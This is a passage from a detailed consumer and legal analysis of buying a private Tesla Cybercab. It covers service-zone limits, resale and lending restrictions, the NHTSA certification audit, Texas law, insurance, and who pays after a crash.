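The size of the Dallas zone is harder to establish. In April it covered about 30 square miles (Dnistran, *Tesla's Robotaxis Just Went Live In Dallas And Houston*), including all of downtown and several areas to the north, such as Highland Park (Axios, *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch*, 2026). On 29 August, Musk reposted a map comparison that showed the zone 158% larger than before (24/7 Wall St., *Tesla's Dallas Robotaxi Zone Is Now 158% Larger Than Before*, 2026). If it started at 30 square miles, it would then have been about 77. But on 27 October, IT之家 still gave its size as 31 square miles.

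Both numbers can be right only if Tesla shrank the zone in the autumn, or if the zone was much smaller than 30 square miles before August. More likely, the October figure was out of date, since it is so close to the one from April. No published measurement dates from after the Cybercab's arrival in Dallas on 19 November. On any of these figures, a Dallas owner gets a small fraction of the area an Austin owner gets. A 31-square-mile zone has the same area as a square less than six miles across.

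Most of these measurements come from enthusiasts and tracking websites that work from Tesla's maps, which tend to show a larger area than the service covers. When Tesla opened a 274-square-mile zone in San Antonio on 9 November, Schock (2026) warned in *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio* that riders in earlier Texas tests could often book trips in only part of the advertised area. IT之家 reports that enthusiasts found the same in Austin.

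Some bookings may fail because no car is close enough, which would not affect an owner whose car is already in the driveway. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had only 34 cars for its whole Houston zone in October. The zone covered 254 square miles, so there was one car for every seven or eight square miles. But if Tesla blocks an address because the software cannot handle the streets around it, the block would affect owners as much as riders.

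### Whether the Cybercab has a smaller zone than the Model Y

The Cybercab and the Model Y probably share a boundary in Austin. Tesla's support page said the Cybercab would offer rides in "limited areas" of the city when it entered service, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla confirms Cybercab rides are only launching in Austin, TX to start*. Tesla used the same phrase for the whole Robotaxi service during its introductory period, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the Cybercab has a smaller zone. Alvarez also writes, citing a Tesla enthusiast on X, that the Austin zone was the Cybercab's "playground". Nothing comparable is known about Dallas.

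The Cybercab may not have been able to use every road inside that boundary. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) describes a passenger's report in September that a 10-minute trip to the Domain, a shopping district in north Austin, had taken 70 minutes because the car could not use highways. Yet Tesla's rider guide, published ten days before that report, explains what happens when a passenger asks the car to pull over on a highway. Tesla evidently designed the car to drive on highways but did not let it use them on that trip. It is unclear whether Tesla has allowed highway driving since.

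### If Tesla moves the boundary

Muller found that the sales agreements let Tesla change the boundaries of the approved areas. The reported terms include no compensation for owners, such as a refund, a lower monthly fee or a buyback of a car whose owner now lives outside the zone. TechSpot describes 30 days' notice for price increases, but it is not known whether Tesla must give any notice before changing the boundaries.

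If Tesla moved a boundary and left an owner's home half a mile outside it, the car could no longer drive home. A car already parked there might not be able to leave. The subscription covers towing, but Tesla might not treat a working car outside the zone as a breakdown. The owner could rent a parking space inside the zone or ask Tesla for permission to sell the car.

It would be less serious if the permitted area no longer included the owner's workplace. The car could still drop its owner near the boundary, and a bus or another ride-hailing service could cover the rest of the trip. But the owner would be paying the full fee for part of a commute.

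Each published figure for the size of Tesla's Austin zone has been higher than the one before, and the zone has more than doubled since the end of August. Over the next year or two, an Austin owner therefore seems more likely to face a temporary closure, for example after a flood or a serious crash, than a permanent cut to the zone. The reported terms offer no compensation for either.

When the first buyers paid their deposits in mid-November, the zone's northern boundary had not yet reached Round Rock or Cedar Park, so a buyer in either suburb would have been ordering a car that could not drive to their home. Three weeks later, the zone had grown to include both suburbs.

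Prospective buyers can check their own addresses in the app before they pay. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi* page, anyone with a Tesla account can sign in, and creating an account doesn't require owning a car. Entering trips between home, work and a few regular destinations is a better test than looking at the map, because it may also reveal addresses inside the boundary on the map that the service won't accept.

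### A week with the car in Austin

Take an owner who lives in Round Rock and works in downtown Austin, about 20 miles away. In one week she commutes on five days, catches a flight, wants to visit friends in San Antonio and has to charge the car. With the zone as it stood in early December, these trips would turn out as follows:

| Trip | Does the zone allow it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Commute between Round Rock and downtown | Yes | Both ends are inside the enlarged zone |
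| Austin's airport | Unclear | Depends on whether Tesla serves the terminal |
| San Antonio | No | The two cities have separate zones |
| Fast charger near home or work | Yes, if the charger is inside the zone | The car can drive there like any other destination |

The commute is allowed, but the direct route is Interstate 35. If Tesla still restricts the Cybercab to ordinary streets, the trip could take much longer than in a car with a driver, although the owner could work or sleep on the way.

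Airport trips are less certain because service areas often exclude airports. IT之家 reported that Tesla's Houston zone still leaves out both of the city's main airports after growing tenfold in October. The published descriptions of the Austin boundary don't make clear whether a private Cybercab may drop its owner at the terminal. If it may not, the owner would need other transport for every flight.

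A Cybercab delivered to an Austin owner has no supported way of reaching San Antonio, about 80 miles away. The battery could comfortably cover the 160-mile round trip, but the software does not support the roughly 50 miles of road between the two cities' zones. San Antonio's zone begins at Loop 1604, the ring road on the city's northern side, according to Schock. Muller writes that the sales agreements restrict road trips or make them subject to Tesla's approval, but it is unclear how Tesla could approve a trip through an area that the software does not support. The owner would have to take a bus or rent a car, and could use a Tesla robotaxi after arriving.

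The charging stop should be easy to fit in, since one a week could be enough if she starts with a full charge. Five days of commuting come to about 200 miles, which at 165 watt-hours a mile uses 33 kilowatt-hours, or a little over two-thirds of the battery. She would need a charger inside the zone, and it would have to be a fast charger if the private version cannot charge from an ordinary wall unit.

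Two of the week's four kinds of trip are therefore possible, one is doubtful and one is ruled out. That may be acceptable for a household with a second, ordinary car. If the Cybercab were her only car, she would have to arrange other transport whenever she wanted to leave greater Austin.

### Why the limit matters more than a limit on FSD

A Model 3 with FSD could make all of these trips, because its owner can take the wheel if the software struggles at the airport or on a rural road. The Cybercab can't make a trip that its zone doesn't fully cover.

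The limit also affects more than daily travel. An owner who takes a job in Denver cannot drive the car there, and could not use it in the city until Tesla opened a zone. The limit would be a more serious problem in a hurricane evacuation. A family told to leave Houston, Miami or Tampa, which are all exposed to hurricanes, could take a Cybercab only as far as the zone's boundary.

An employee can get into one of Tesla's Model Y robotaxis and drive it away, but a Cybercab outside its zone needs a tow truck.

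### Expansion since the offer

Musk has said that the rollout will expand subject to "regulatory approval", TechSpot reports. After the November offer, Tesla started Cybercab rides in Dallas on 19 November and enlarged the Austin zone in early December. According to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, it has also announced that Cybercabs will start carrying passengers in Miami on 10 December. In October, Tesla had named Las Vegas, Phoenix and Jacksonville as future Robotaxi cities, along with San Antonio, which opened in November.

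If Elluswamy's statement holds, private owners will also be able to use their cars in each new city. People who live there may still be unable to buy one, as in the Florida cities.

Regulation explains only part of the present limits. It strongly influences which states Tesla enters, and Kothari attributes the concentration in Texas and Florida to their lighter rules. Within a city, Tesla has much more freedom. It drew the enlarged Houston zone in the shape of a rocket, which Lambert compares to the phallic outline it gave the Austin zone in 2025. Regulators and the limits of Tesla's software therefore do not fully determine the boundaries. If an owner lives near the edge of a zone, a choice Tesla made for its taxi business or for fun may determine whether the car can come home.

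## What owners may and may not do with the car

Inside the zone, an owner can use the Cybercab for private trips, but needs Tesla's permission to earn money with it, lend it, sell it or have it altered. Muller gives the main account of these rules. Schock (2026), in *Cybercab kaufen*, adds several details, mostly from Klender's article on the fine print. Schock used AI tools to write the piece and worked from another outlet's report, so the details only he gives are less certain. He and Muller agree on the main points, including the $50,000 penalty.

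### Earning money

Owners may not use the car for ride-hailing or deliveries unless Tesla authorizes it. According to Schock, the same rule covers renting the car out, and Tesla's permission must be in writing. Neither he nor Muller mentions a fine for breaking this rule, but Tesla can suspend autonomous driving if an owner violates the agreement.

Anderson, citing Electrek, writes that owners also cannot add a Cybercab to Tesla's own Robotaxi service, although Musk presented the car in 2024 partly as a way for owners to earn money. TechSpot reports that Ashok Elluswamy has suggested the second quarter of 2027 as a possible date for letting customers' cars join. A buyer who takes delivery in late December would make three subscription payments, or $897, before that quarter begins and a total of six, or $1,794, by its end.

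Elluswamy did not promise that date, and it is unclear whether Tesla would admit private Cybercabs at the same time as the older Teslas whose owners are also waiting.

For now, anyone who wants to sell rides has to use Tesla's commercial form, headed "Help Us Build Our Robotaxi Network", according to Teslarati's *Tesla hints its already prepping for Cybercab fleet orders*.

The limit of private use is less clear. Muller describes a ban on earning money through ride-hailing and delivery, while Schock writes that the contract allows only private, non-commercial use. A piano teacher who rides to her pupils' homes earns money from lessons, not from ride-hailing or delivery, so Muller's version would allow the trips, but Schock's might not. Self-employed buyers would be wise to get a written answer from Tesla.

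### Lending the car

Owners generally have to ride along when someone else uses the car. Tesla can authorize exceptions through its app. Since the Cybercab has two seats, an owner who rides along can take only one other person.

An owner at home might want to send the car to collect her husband from work. The empty outward trip should be technically possible, because Tesla's robotaxis routinely drive to their passengers with nobody aboard. On the way back her husband would be alone in the car, so she would apparently need an exception. Muller lists this case among the open questions about the offer and adds that the agreements restrict such uses or require Tesla's approval for them.

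How much the rule matters depends on how the exceptions work. If she can add her husband to the app permanently, the rule is a small nuisance. If she has to ask before every trip, or if Tesla often refuses, the car is much less useful to a couple. They could also ask whether they can both sign the purchase agreement, which might make him an owner too.

Sending the car for a teenager may be harder, because Tesla might also set a minimum age. Its *FSD Supervised Rideshare Terms of Service*, which cover the rides it offers in cars with a human driver supervising the software, require passengers to be at least 18 to ride unaccompanied. Passengers aged 13 to 17 may ride only as guests of the adult who requested the car, who must stay with them for the entire ride.

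These rules don't apply to private Cybercabs, and Tesla could reasonably be more lenient with owners. A parent who sends the family car for a son or daughter has consented to the trip, whereas a taxi company has to check for consent. But Tesla does not let a 16-year-old ride alone even with an adult at the wheel, so it may be reluctant to allow it in a car with no adult in it. For now, parents will probably have to go along on the school run.

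The lending rule could also affect people who buy the car for a relative. If a son buys a Cybercab for his mother because her eyesight is failing, she needs an exception to ride in it alone. It would be simpler for her to buy the car herself.

### Alterations and misuse

Schock reports that owners may not wrap the car in colored film, tint the windows or fit different wheels unless Tesla or an authorized provider does the work. The rule is probably for safety. A badly fitted wrap could cover a camera, and different wheels can change how the car brakes and turns. The rule also means an owner can't take the car to the cheapest local shop for this work.

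Schock also describes a system of "strikes" for safety violations and misuse. An owner with repeated strikes can lose autonomous driving for a week. Tesla would presumably keep that week's share of the subscription fee, about $70, since it gives no partial refunds when it cuts off access.

It is not known what leads to a strike. On Tesla's other cars, the obvious offense is not watching the road, but a Cybercab has no driver. It is also not known whether a guest's behavior counts against the owner. If it does, owners have reason to be careful about who borrows the car, even with Tesla's approval.

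### Suspension and remote disabling

Only the subscription software can drive the Cybercab, so a suspended car stays where it is parked.

The owner would then need a tow truck to move the car. The subscription normally covers towing, but it is unclear whether it does during a suspension.

The suspension clause applies if the agreement "is violated", in Potter's words. Under that wording, an owner could face the same penalty for having the windows tinted at the wrong shop as for running an unauthorized taxi, a much more serious breach. The reported terms include no warning period, chance to fix the breach or right to appeal.

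Tesla can also disable the car remotely after an unauthorized resale. Suspending the seller's subscription might not stop a resale, because the new owner could try to open their own, but disabling the car would. Anyone offered a used Cybercab should therefore see Tesla's written consent before paying. Otherwise they may own a car that doesn't move and have a claim only against the seller.

### Selling the car

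An owner may not sell or transfer the car without Tesla's permission, which Schock says must be in writing. The penalty for an unauthorized sale or transfer is at least $50,000.

Schock adds that Tesla has the right to buy the car back at a market value that Tesla determines. There is no used market yet, so the owner has nothing to compare the offer with, and Tesla's decisions on the fee and the zones also affect the car's value.

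The word "transfer" could cover more than sales. Cars also change hands through gifts, divorces and inheritance, and an insurer that pays for a written-off car usually takes ownership of it. Tesla would have little reason to object to most of these transfers, but it is not known whether the agreement exempts them.

### The Cybertruck precedent

Tesla has tried a resale ban before, on the Cybertruck, its electric pickup. In November 2023, shortly before the first deliveries, it added a clause to its order agreement barring buyers from selling the truck in the first year. According to the wording quoted by Fortune (2023), if an owner broke the rule, or Tesla reasonably believed they were about to, the company could go to court to block the transfer, or demand the greater of $50,000 and the full amount the owner received.

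According to Edmunds, owners who needed to sell had to notify Tesla in writing and convince it that they had a good reason. Tesla could then buy the truck back at the purchase price, minus wear and tear, repair costs, and 25 cents per mile driven. If Tesla declined, the owner needed its written consent to sell to someone else. Tesla could also refuse to sell future cars to anyone who broke the agreement.

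The press reported the ban over a weekend, and Tesla had removed it from its US agreement by the following Tuesday, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Cybertruck Anti-Flipping Clause Quietly Removed*. A month later, customers invited to order the Foundation Series, the first and more expensive version of the Cybertruck, found the same wording in their contracts, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Cybertruck's $50,000 No-Resale Clause Returns*.

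The rule was aimed at speculators, but it also affected Blaine Raddon, a Tesla enthusiast in Salt Lake City. Soon after receiving his $100,000 truck, he divorced and moved from a house to an apartment complex, where the truck did not fit in the parking garage. Fortune (2024) reported that he could not sell it within the year without facing the $50,000 penalty and a lifetime ban on buying from Tesla.

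Tesla dropped the ban for good by mid-2024. Fortune gives Raddon's case as part of the reason, while Electrek's *Tesla makes Signature Edition buyers sign no-resale agreement with $50,000 penalty* attributes the change to supply catching up with demand. Early trucks had sold for $200,000 to $350,000 on the used market, and once those premiums were gone, a ban had little left to prevent. The supply explanation is more convincing because Tesla had already restored the rule once after bad publicity.

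Tesla never publicly enforced the penalty against a Cybertruck seller, Electrek writes, though some owners said it had blacklisted them from future purchases.

In 2026 Tesla used nearly the same terms for the Signature Edition, a final run of 350 Model S and Model X cars. The Cybercab's terms differ from both earlier versions:

| | Cybertruck | Signature Edition | Cybercab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the ban | One year | One year | No end date reported |
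| Price | About $100,000 | $159,420 | $29,990 |
| Penalty | $50,000 or the sale proceeds, whichever is greater | Same as Cybertruck | At least $50,000 |
| Minimum penalty as a share of the price | 50% | 31% | 167% |
| Tesla's buyback price | Purchase price less mileage, wear and repairs | Same as Cybertruck | Market value set by Tesla |
| Can the owner drive it by hand? | Yes | Yes | No |

Most importantly, neither Muller nor Schock mentions a date after which a Cybercab owner may sell freely. A Cybertruck owner could do so after a year, and Raddon could have waited that long by renting a parking space elsewhere. If there is no such date for the Cybercab, the owner will need Tesla's consent to sell even a ten-year-old car worth a few thousand dollars, and the minimum penalty for selling without it will still be $50,000.

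The buyback rule is also vaguer than the Cybertruck's, because it gives owners no formula for checking Tesla's offer. Under the Cybertruck formula, an owner who had driven a Cybercab 10,000 miles could expect an offer of $27,490 before deductions for wear and repairs.

### Would the penalty hold up in court?

There are good reasons to doubt that Tesla could enforce the $50,000 charge for resale. Electrek notes that courts in many states are skeptical of agreed damages that punish a breach instead of estimating the harm it causes, and it doubts that Tesla loses $50,000 when someone resells a $159,420 car. The case for doubt is much stronger for a car that costs $29,990.

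Texas's Business and Commerce Code lets a buyer and seller of goods agree on damages in advance, but the sum must be reasonable given the expected or actual harm and the difficulty of proving the loss. An unreasonably large sum is void as a penalty. The Texas Supreme Court set out a similar test for contracts in general in *Phillips v. Phillips* (1991), which requires that the harm be hard to estimate and the sum be a reasonable forecast of fair compensation.

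Tesla could argue that the harm to it is hard to estimate, because an early Cybercab owned by an unknown buyer might damage the company's reputation or disrupt its pilot.

The size of the $50,000 minimum is harder to justify. Tesla has already received the full price of the car, and it loses no subscription income if the new owner subscribes. Even if a resale cost Tesla ten years of subscription payments, that would be $35,581 at the current fee, and Tesla would save the cost of providing the service. The minimum is also the same for a new car and a worn-out one, so it looks more like a deterrent than an estimate of Tesla's loss.

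An owner who relied on this would still be taking a risk. The person who broke the contract normally has to show that the sum is a penalty, and a private arbitrator might decide the case if Tesla has carried over the arbitration clause from its ordinary order agreement. Even if a court or arbitrator struck out the $50,000, the owner would not necessarily be free to sell, and Tesla could still claim any loss it could prove.

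Tesla may never need to sue, because it can disable the Cybercab. The owner or the new buyer would then have to start the legal fight without a working car, which makes the $50,000 less important than it looks. With the Signature Edition, Electrek thought the threat of a blacklist would deter buyers more than the money would.

### Tesla's reasons and the critics' objections

Tesla has not publicly explained the limits on resale, lending and paid rides. The closest statements are the line in its invitation email about limited initial availability and Musk's remark that the first private customers would be more or less beta testers. Neither was about these restrictions, so the reasons below are inferences.

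Scarcity is the usual reason for a resale ban. Ford barred buyers of its half-million-dollar GT sports car from reselling it within two years, and got into a dispute with the wrestler John Cena when he sold his, according to TechRadar's *Buying a Cybertruck?*. The first private Cybercabs will also be scarce, and buyers might pay well over $29,990 for one. But this scarcity is largely Tesla's choice, since it was reportedly building the cars faster than it could put them into service. Scarcity also doesn't justify an open-ended ban, only one lasting about a year.

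The lack of manual controls is a better reason for Tesla to keep some control after the sale. Its software drives the car on every trip, and its staff have to help when the car gets stuck, so the company needs to know who owns the car and who is riding in it. A duty to register each new owner and regular guest would be enough for that, so Tesla doesn't need the right to refuse a buyer altogether. It already carries strangers in its robotaxis once they have an account and have accepted its rules.

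The ban on paid rides benefits Tesla commercially, because private owners could otherwise undercut its fares in the same zones. It may also be a precaution while insurers and regulators work out how to treat these cars. The date Elluswamy gave suggests that Tesla intends the ban to be temporary.

Critics see a change in what it means to own a car. Fix (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a car you can't drive*, asks what happens to people's freedom when they no longer control the vehicle. Muller writes that owners could give up some of the freedoms that normally come with a car, and Schock thinks the buyer gets something closer to a conditional right of use than ownership.

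Schock's description fits the restrictions but not the costs. The owner pays for insurance, registration, charging, parking and cleaning, and bears the loss if the car falls in value. People who lease a car usually can't sell it or rent it out either, but they can return it when the lease ends, and the leasing company normally bears the loss if it is worth less than expected. A Cybercab owner who wants to sell depends on Tesla to approve a buyer or make a fair offer itself.

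## Safety certification, Texas law, insurance and crashes

Car manufacturers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet every applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS), and they don't need federal approval before selling them. NHTSA can check the certification afterwards. Tesla certified the Cybercab this way, and NHTSA has been examining the certification since the day the car entered service. TechSpot points out that private sales began before the agency had decided whether the car is legal.

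### Certification and exemption

The standards set detailed rules for crash protection and for equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. Most new models are never audited, because regulators investigate only certifications they suspect of breaking the rules, according to Fortune (2026). But a manufacturer breaks the law if it certifies a car when, with reasonable care, it would have known that the certificate was materially false.

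A company whose car does not meet a standard can apply to NHTSA for an exemption under its Part 555 regulation. The company usually has to show that the car is at least as safe overall as one that complies. An exemption on that ground lasts up to two years, can be renewed, and covers no more than 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months. NHTSA can also attach conditions. It plans to set terms that put exempted driverless cars under "enhanced and continuing oversight", according to Wccftech's *Tesla Shares Rise By 4% After NHTSA Letter*.

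Tesla would rather not apply for an exemption, and the sales cap alone explains why. An exemption would let it sell 2,500 Cybercabs a year, which is 2% of the 125,000 it has built the capacity to make.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has tried both self-certification and an exemption. It certified its own car without a steering wheel in July 2022, and NHTSA opened an investigation in March 2023 (Gear Live, 2026). The following year, three agency employees went to a Zoox facility in Las Vegas with calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape. They recorded apparent violations of eight standards, including missing brake pedals, mirrors, windshield wipers and defoggers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Zoox eventually agreed to stop claiming that its cars met the standards. It received an exemption in July 2026 (Stan, 2026).

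Tesla has never applied for an exemption. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) argued that the Zoox ruling made Tesla even less likely to apply, because the fine print gave the company reason to think it could skip the process.

### NHTSA's audit query

NHTSA opened its inquiry, audit query AQ26002, on 3 September and estimated that it covered 1,000 cars. NHTSA's opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), notes that the cars lack "permanently attached, conventional manual controls" and lists the brake pedal, gas pedal, steering wheel and mirrors. The agency wants to see the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, and to know how far Tesla relied on a decision that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

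NHTSA changed the relevant standards in 2022, so the missing steering wheel is not a violation in itself. The missing brake pedal is a much bigger problem for Tesla.

On 10 September the agency followed up with a special order, a legal demand for answers under oath. The order contains 21 requests, and failing to answer them fully and truthfully can cost Tesla up to $139 million, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla also received a special order in 2023, about driver monitoring in Autopilot (NHTSA, 2023).

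Request 19 concerns the brake standard, FMVSS 135, which requires a foot control to activate the service brakes. NHTSA reminded Tesla that no manufacturer can certify compliance with that provision without a foot-operated brake, and asked how the Cybercab meets it, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026). Other requests deal with mirrors and with turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. In request nine, NHTSA demands any information suggesting the car does not comply, even from tests Tesla considers invalid.

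Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers do not apply to a car without one. The argument is sensible for mirrors, since nobody in a Cybercab needs to look behind. It is weaker for the brakes, because the standard explicitly requires a foot control and NHTSA has already told Tesla how it interprets that wording.

The hidden joystick that Potter mentions matters to the certification because it suggests that a person can drive the car. NHTSA asked whether a human can drive the Cybercab with temporarily attached controls, and whether Tesla relied on such controls to certify it. If Tesla did, it also has to explain why removing them afterwards is legal, since federal law forbids manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment. The order does not establish that Tesla relied on such controls or removed them. A joystick would not solve the brake problem, because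 people operate joysticks by hand.

Tesla's answers were due on 30 September. It asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). Tesla replied, but the public version is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Buyers therefore cannot read Tesla's argument that the car they are ordering is legal. No NHTSA decision had been reported by 5 December.

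NHTSA is meanwhile rewriting the rules. When it opened the query, it said it had begun work on eight changes, including to the standards for brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, and hoped to finish in the coming months. It said the existing standards remain in force until then. Tesla's Lars Moravy has described the agency as a partner, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Axios thinks Tesla is betting that its reading of the rules will survive, or that Washington will change them before the dispute matters.

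That looks like a reasonable risk for Tesla. It is a bigger risk for someone who buys a car now, because a manufacturer has to certify that each car meets the standards in force when it was built. A new brake rule in 2027 would not automatically make a false certification from 2026 valid.

### What an adverse finding could mean for owners

If NHTSA finds that the Cybercab violates a standard, federal law requires Tesla to notify owners and remedy the violation free of charge. Tesla could repair the car, replace it with an equivalent one, or refund the purchase price minus a reasonable allowance for depreciation. If it chose to repair the car but did not fix it adequately within a reasonable time, it would have to offer a replacement or a refund.

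Most such recalls are minor. In 2025 Tesla recalled cars whose parking lights were brighter than FMVSS 108, the lighting standard, allows. It released a free software update and notified owners by letter, and they did not have to take any action (NHTSA, 2025).

Software cannot add a brake pedal, however. The table separates the legal rules from what they might mean for a Cybercab.

| Outcome | What federal law provides | What is speculation |
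|---|---|---|
| Recall | Tesla must notify owners and provide a free remedy | Whether NHTSA will order one, and for which standards |
| Repair | Free, and adequate within a reasonable time | Whether Tesla could fit a pedal or mirrors that satisfy the rules |
| Repurchase | A refund less depreciation is one of the permitted remedies | Whether Tesla would prefer it to a difficult repair |
| Halt to sales | Tesla may not sell new cars that violate a standard | How long a halt would last, and whether new rules would end it |
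| No remedy | Tesla may ask NHTSA to rule that a violation has no real effect on safety | Whether the agency would accept this for a missing brake pedal |

A refund would cover the purchase price, but the law does not mention subscription fees. An owner who had paid $299 a month for a year would probably have to fight for that money separately.

The ban on selling a noncompliant car does not apply to a private owner who bought it in good faith and later resells it, and keeping one is not a federal offense. NHTSA has no general power to order private cars off the road. Tesla could stop the cars itself because it controls their software.

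The Zoox dispute suggests that a forced repurchase is unlikely soon. It ended in a negotiated exemption after more than two years, and experts told the Inquirer that many of the violations did not necessarily raise doubts about the car's safety. But Zoox kept its cars, whereas Tesla is selling some, and private owners will have no part in negotiating any later settlement with the government.

### Texas law

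A 2017 Texas law, now in chapter 545 of the state's Transportation Code, allows a vehicle to operate without a licensed human driver while its automated driving system is engaged. The vehicle must carry a recording device, be able to obey traffic law, and have a Texas title, registration and liability insurance. Cities cannot add their own rules, so Austin could not ban private Cybercabs.

Since 2021, Texas has also exempted cars built only to drive themselves from state equipment rules meant to help a human driver. A Cybercab without mirrors therefore does not break Texas equipment law, whatever NHTSA decides.

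The 2017 law does require the automated driving system to comply with applicable federal law and safety standards. If NHTSA ruled against Tesla, Texas could argue that private Cybercabs no longer meet this requirement. Tesla could reply that the requirement applies to the driving system, not the brake pedal, and that no federal standard covers driving systems. No court appears to have settled the question.

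#### State authorization

In 2025 the legislature added a permit requirement through Senate Bill 2807. Since 28 May 2026, a company has needed authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to carry passengers or goods in driverless vehicles "in furtherance of a commercial enterprise". The applicant must confirm that its vehicles meet the conditions of the 2017 law and can stop safely on their own if the system fails. It must also give the state a plan for how police and fire crews should deal with the vehicles. The department can suspend or cancel an authorization if the vehicles endanger the public.

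Texas's permit requirement covers Tesla's Robotaxi service. As worded, it does not apply to an owner who rides a Cybercab to the supermarket, because she is not transporting anyone for a business. She would need only the usual title, registration and insurance.

Two cases are less certain. A baker who sends bread to a market stall in her Cybercab is carrying goods for a business, so she could need authorization even if Tesla had no objection. Someone could also argue that Tesla itself runs private Cybercabs commercially, since it drives them for a monthly fee. If the department agreed, Tesla would need the permit, and losing it could stop private cars as well as taxis. Muller lists the regulation of personally owned robotaxis among the open questions about the offer.

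#### Who counts as the operator

Texas treats "the owner of the automated driving system" as the vehicle's operator when police or courts assess whether the vehicle obeyed traffic law, even if that person is not in the car. This wording alone does not make clear whether the buyer or Tesla would be ticketed if a private Cybercab ran a red light.

The television presenter Jeremy Clarkson wrote that a Cybercab he rode in "seemingly went through some red lights", according to Anderson. The statute defines the driving system as hardware and software together. In Tesla's own fleet, Tesla owns both, so it clearly owns the system. When Tesla sells a Cybercab, the buyer owns the cameras and the computer but only subscribes to the software, so it is less clear who owns the system.

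The owner of the system seems to be Tesla rather than the buyer, because a fine is supposed to change how the car drives, and only Tesla can do that. But the wording could also mean the buyer, so she should check whether the purchase agreement names her as the system's owner or makes her pay for traffic tickets.

### Insurance

Tesla requires owners to buy their own insurance, even though its software does all the driving.

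Texas requires liability insurance for driverless cars, as it does for other cars, so owners would need it even without Tesla's rule. The minimum is $30,000 for each injured person, $60,000 for all injuries in one crash and $25,000 for property damage. Liability insurance covers only harm to other people, so an owner would need collision coverage to be paid for crash damage to her own Cybercab. A lender would normally require it.

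Muller says it is unclear which companies will sell these policies. Tesla's own insurance arm is the obvious candidate. It already sells car insurance in Texas, but it sets prices partly by a "Safety Score" based on driving habits such as hard braking and following too closely, and a Cybercab's owner does not drive it. Tesla has not announced an insurance policy or premium for private Cybercabs.

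Another possible seller is Lemonade, an online insurer. In January 2026 it announced that it would cut its per-mile rate for Teslas by about half while FSD is driving. The product started in Arizona and covers cars with a human driver, but it suggests that at least one insurer outside Tesla is willing to set rates for driving done by the software.

The Cybercab's insurance premium should depend on the software's crash record, the cost of repairs and who pays when the software is at fault. Insurers have little data on any of these because the car is new, so they may charge much more at first to cover the uncertainty. Each $50 a month in premiums adds $3,000 to the cost of the car over five years.

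Invited buyers would do well to get a written insurance quote before paying the deposit, and to tell the insurer that the car has no manual controls, since a standard policy might not be designed for such a car. Owners will probably need different cover if Tesla later lets them offer paid rides, because personal car policies commonly exclude carrying paying passengers.

### A crash, step by step

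No private deliveries have been reported yet, so the only known crashes involve Tesla's own Cybercabs. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash*, reports that one lost a door panel in Philadelphia, where Tesla had no permit to run robotaxis, and that it is unknown who was at fault.

Suppose an owner is riding in her Cybercab in Austin when it turns left in front of an oncoming pickup. The pickup needs $20,000 of repairs, and its driver has $80,000 in medical bills and lost wages. The Cybercab needs $12,000 of repairs, and the owner has a broken wrist that costs $9,000 to treat. She carries the Texas minimum in liability insurance, plus collision coverage with a $1,000 deductible.

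#### Who pays first

The quickest money usually comes from each person's own insurance. The owner's collision coverage pays $11,000 toward the Cybercab, and she pays the remaining $1,000. Her health insurance pays for most of her wrist treatment. Unless the customer has rejected it in writing, a Texas car policy includes at least $2,500 of personal injury protection, which pays regardless of fault. If the truck driver has similar coverage, it pays for some of his losses.

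He can also claim against the owner's liability policy, which pays only what she legally owes. In an ordinary crash, a careless driver owes the other driver compensation, but this owner was only a passenger. Unless she had ignored a warning, skipped a repair or otherwise contributed to the crash, her insurer can argue that she owes nothing.

The insurer might still settle to avoid a lawsuit. It would then pay the $20,000 for the truck and up to $30,000 for the injuries, leaving the truck driver $50,000 short. If it refuses, he has only his own insurance and a claim against Tesla for the full $100,000. Her liability policy is worth having either way, because it normally pays for a lawyer if he sues her.

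Texas law makes the owner of the driving system the operator "solely" for judging compliance with traffic law, so that rule does not decide who owes compensation.

#### The truck driver's claim against Tesla

The truck driver can sue Tesla for selling a defective product or for negligence. To prove a design defect under Texas law, he must show that a safer alternative design existed and would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. For software, that could mean showing that a different version would have waited for the truck to pass. He would need the car's recordings and expert witnesses, and Tesla would hold much of the evidence. A $100,000 claim may barely cover the cost of the case, so many people in his position would settle.

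The certification dispute could also affect his claim. Texas law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met a federal safety standard governing the risk in question. No federal standard governs when a driverless car may turn left, so the presumption probably would not help Tesla here. It might help if the brakes had failed, but Tesla could lose it if NHTSA found that the brakes did not comply. Under federal law, meeting the standards does not by itself shield a manufacturer from lawsuits.

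If a jury assigned 90% of the responsibility to Tesla and 10% to the owner because she had ignored a recall notice, the truck driver could collect the whole $100,000 from Tesla. Texas makes a defendant with more than half the responsibility liable for all the damages. Tesla could then try to recover $10,000 from the owner, and her liability insurance should cover it.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay $243 million, most of it punitive damages. The jury assigned the other 67% to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone, but a Cybercab has no driver who could share the blame.

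#### The owner's own claims

The owner can sue Tesla over her wrist much as the truck driver can over his injuries, but only she has signed Tesla's contracts. If these include the arbitration clause from Tesla's ordinary order agreement and she has not opted out, a private arbitrator would probably hear her case, while the truck driver could go to court. Her contract might also limit Tesla's liability to one monthly payment. Courts are reluctant to enforce such limits for personal injuries, and Texas law presumes them unfair when consumer goods injure someone.

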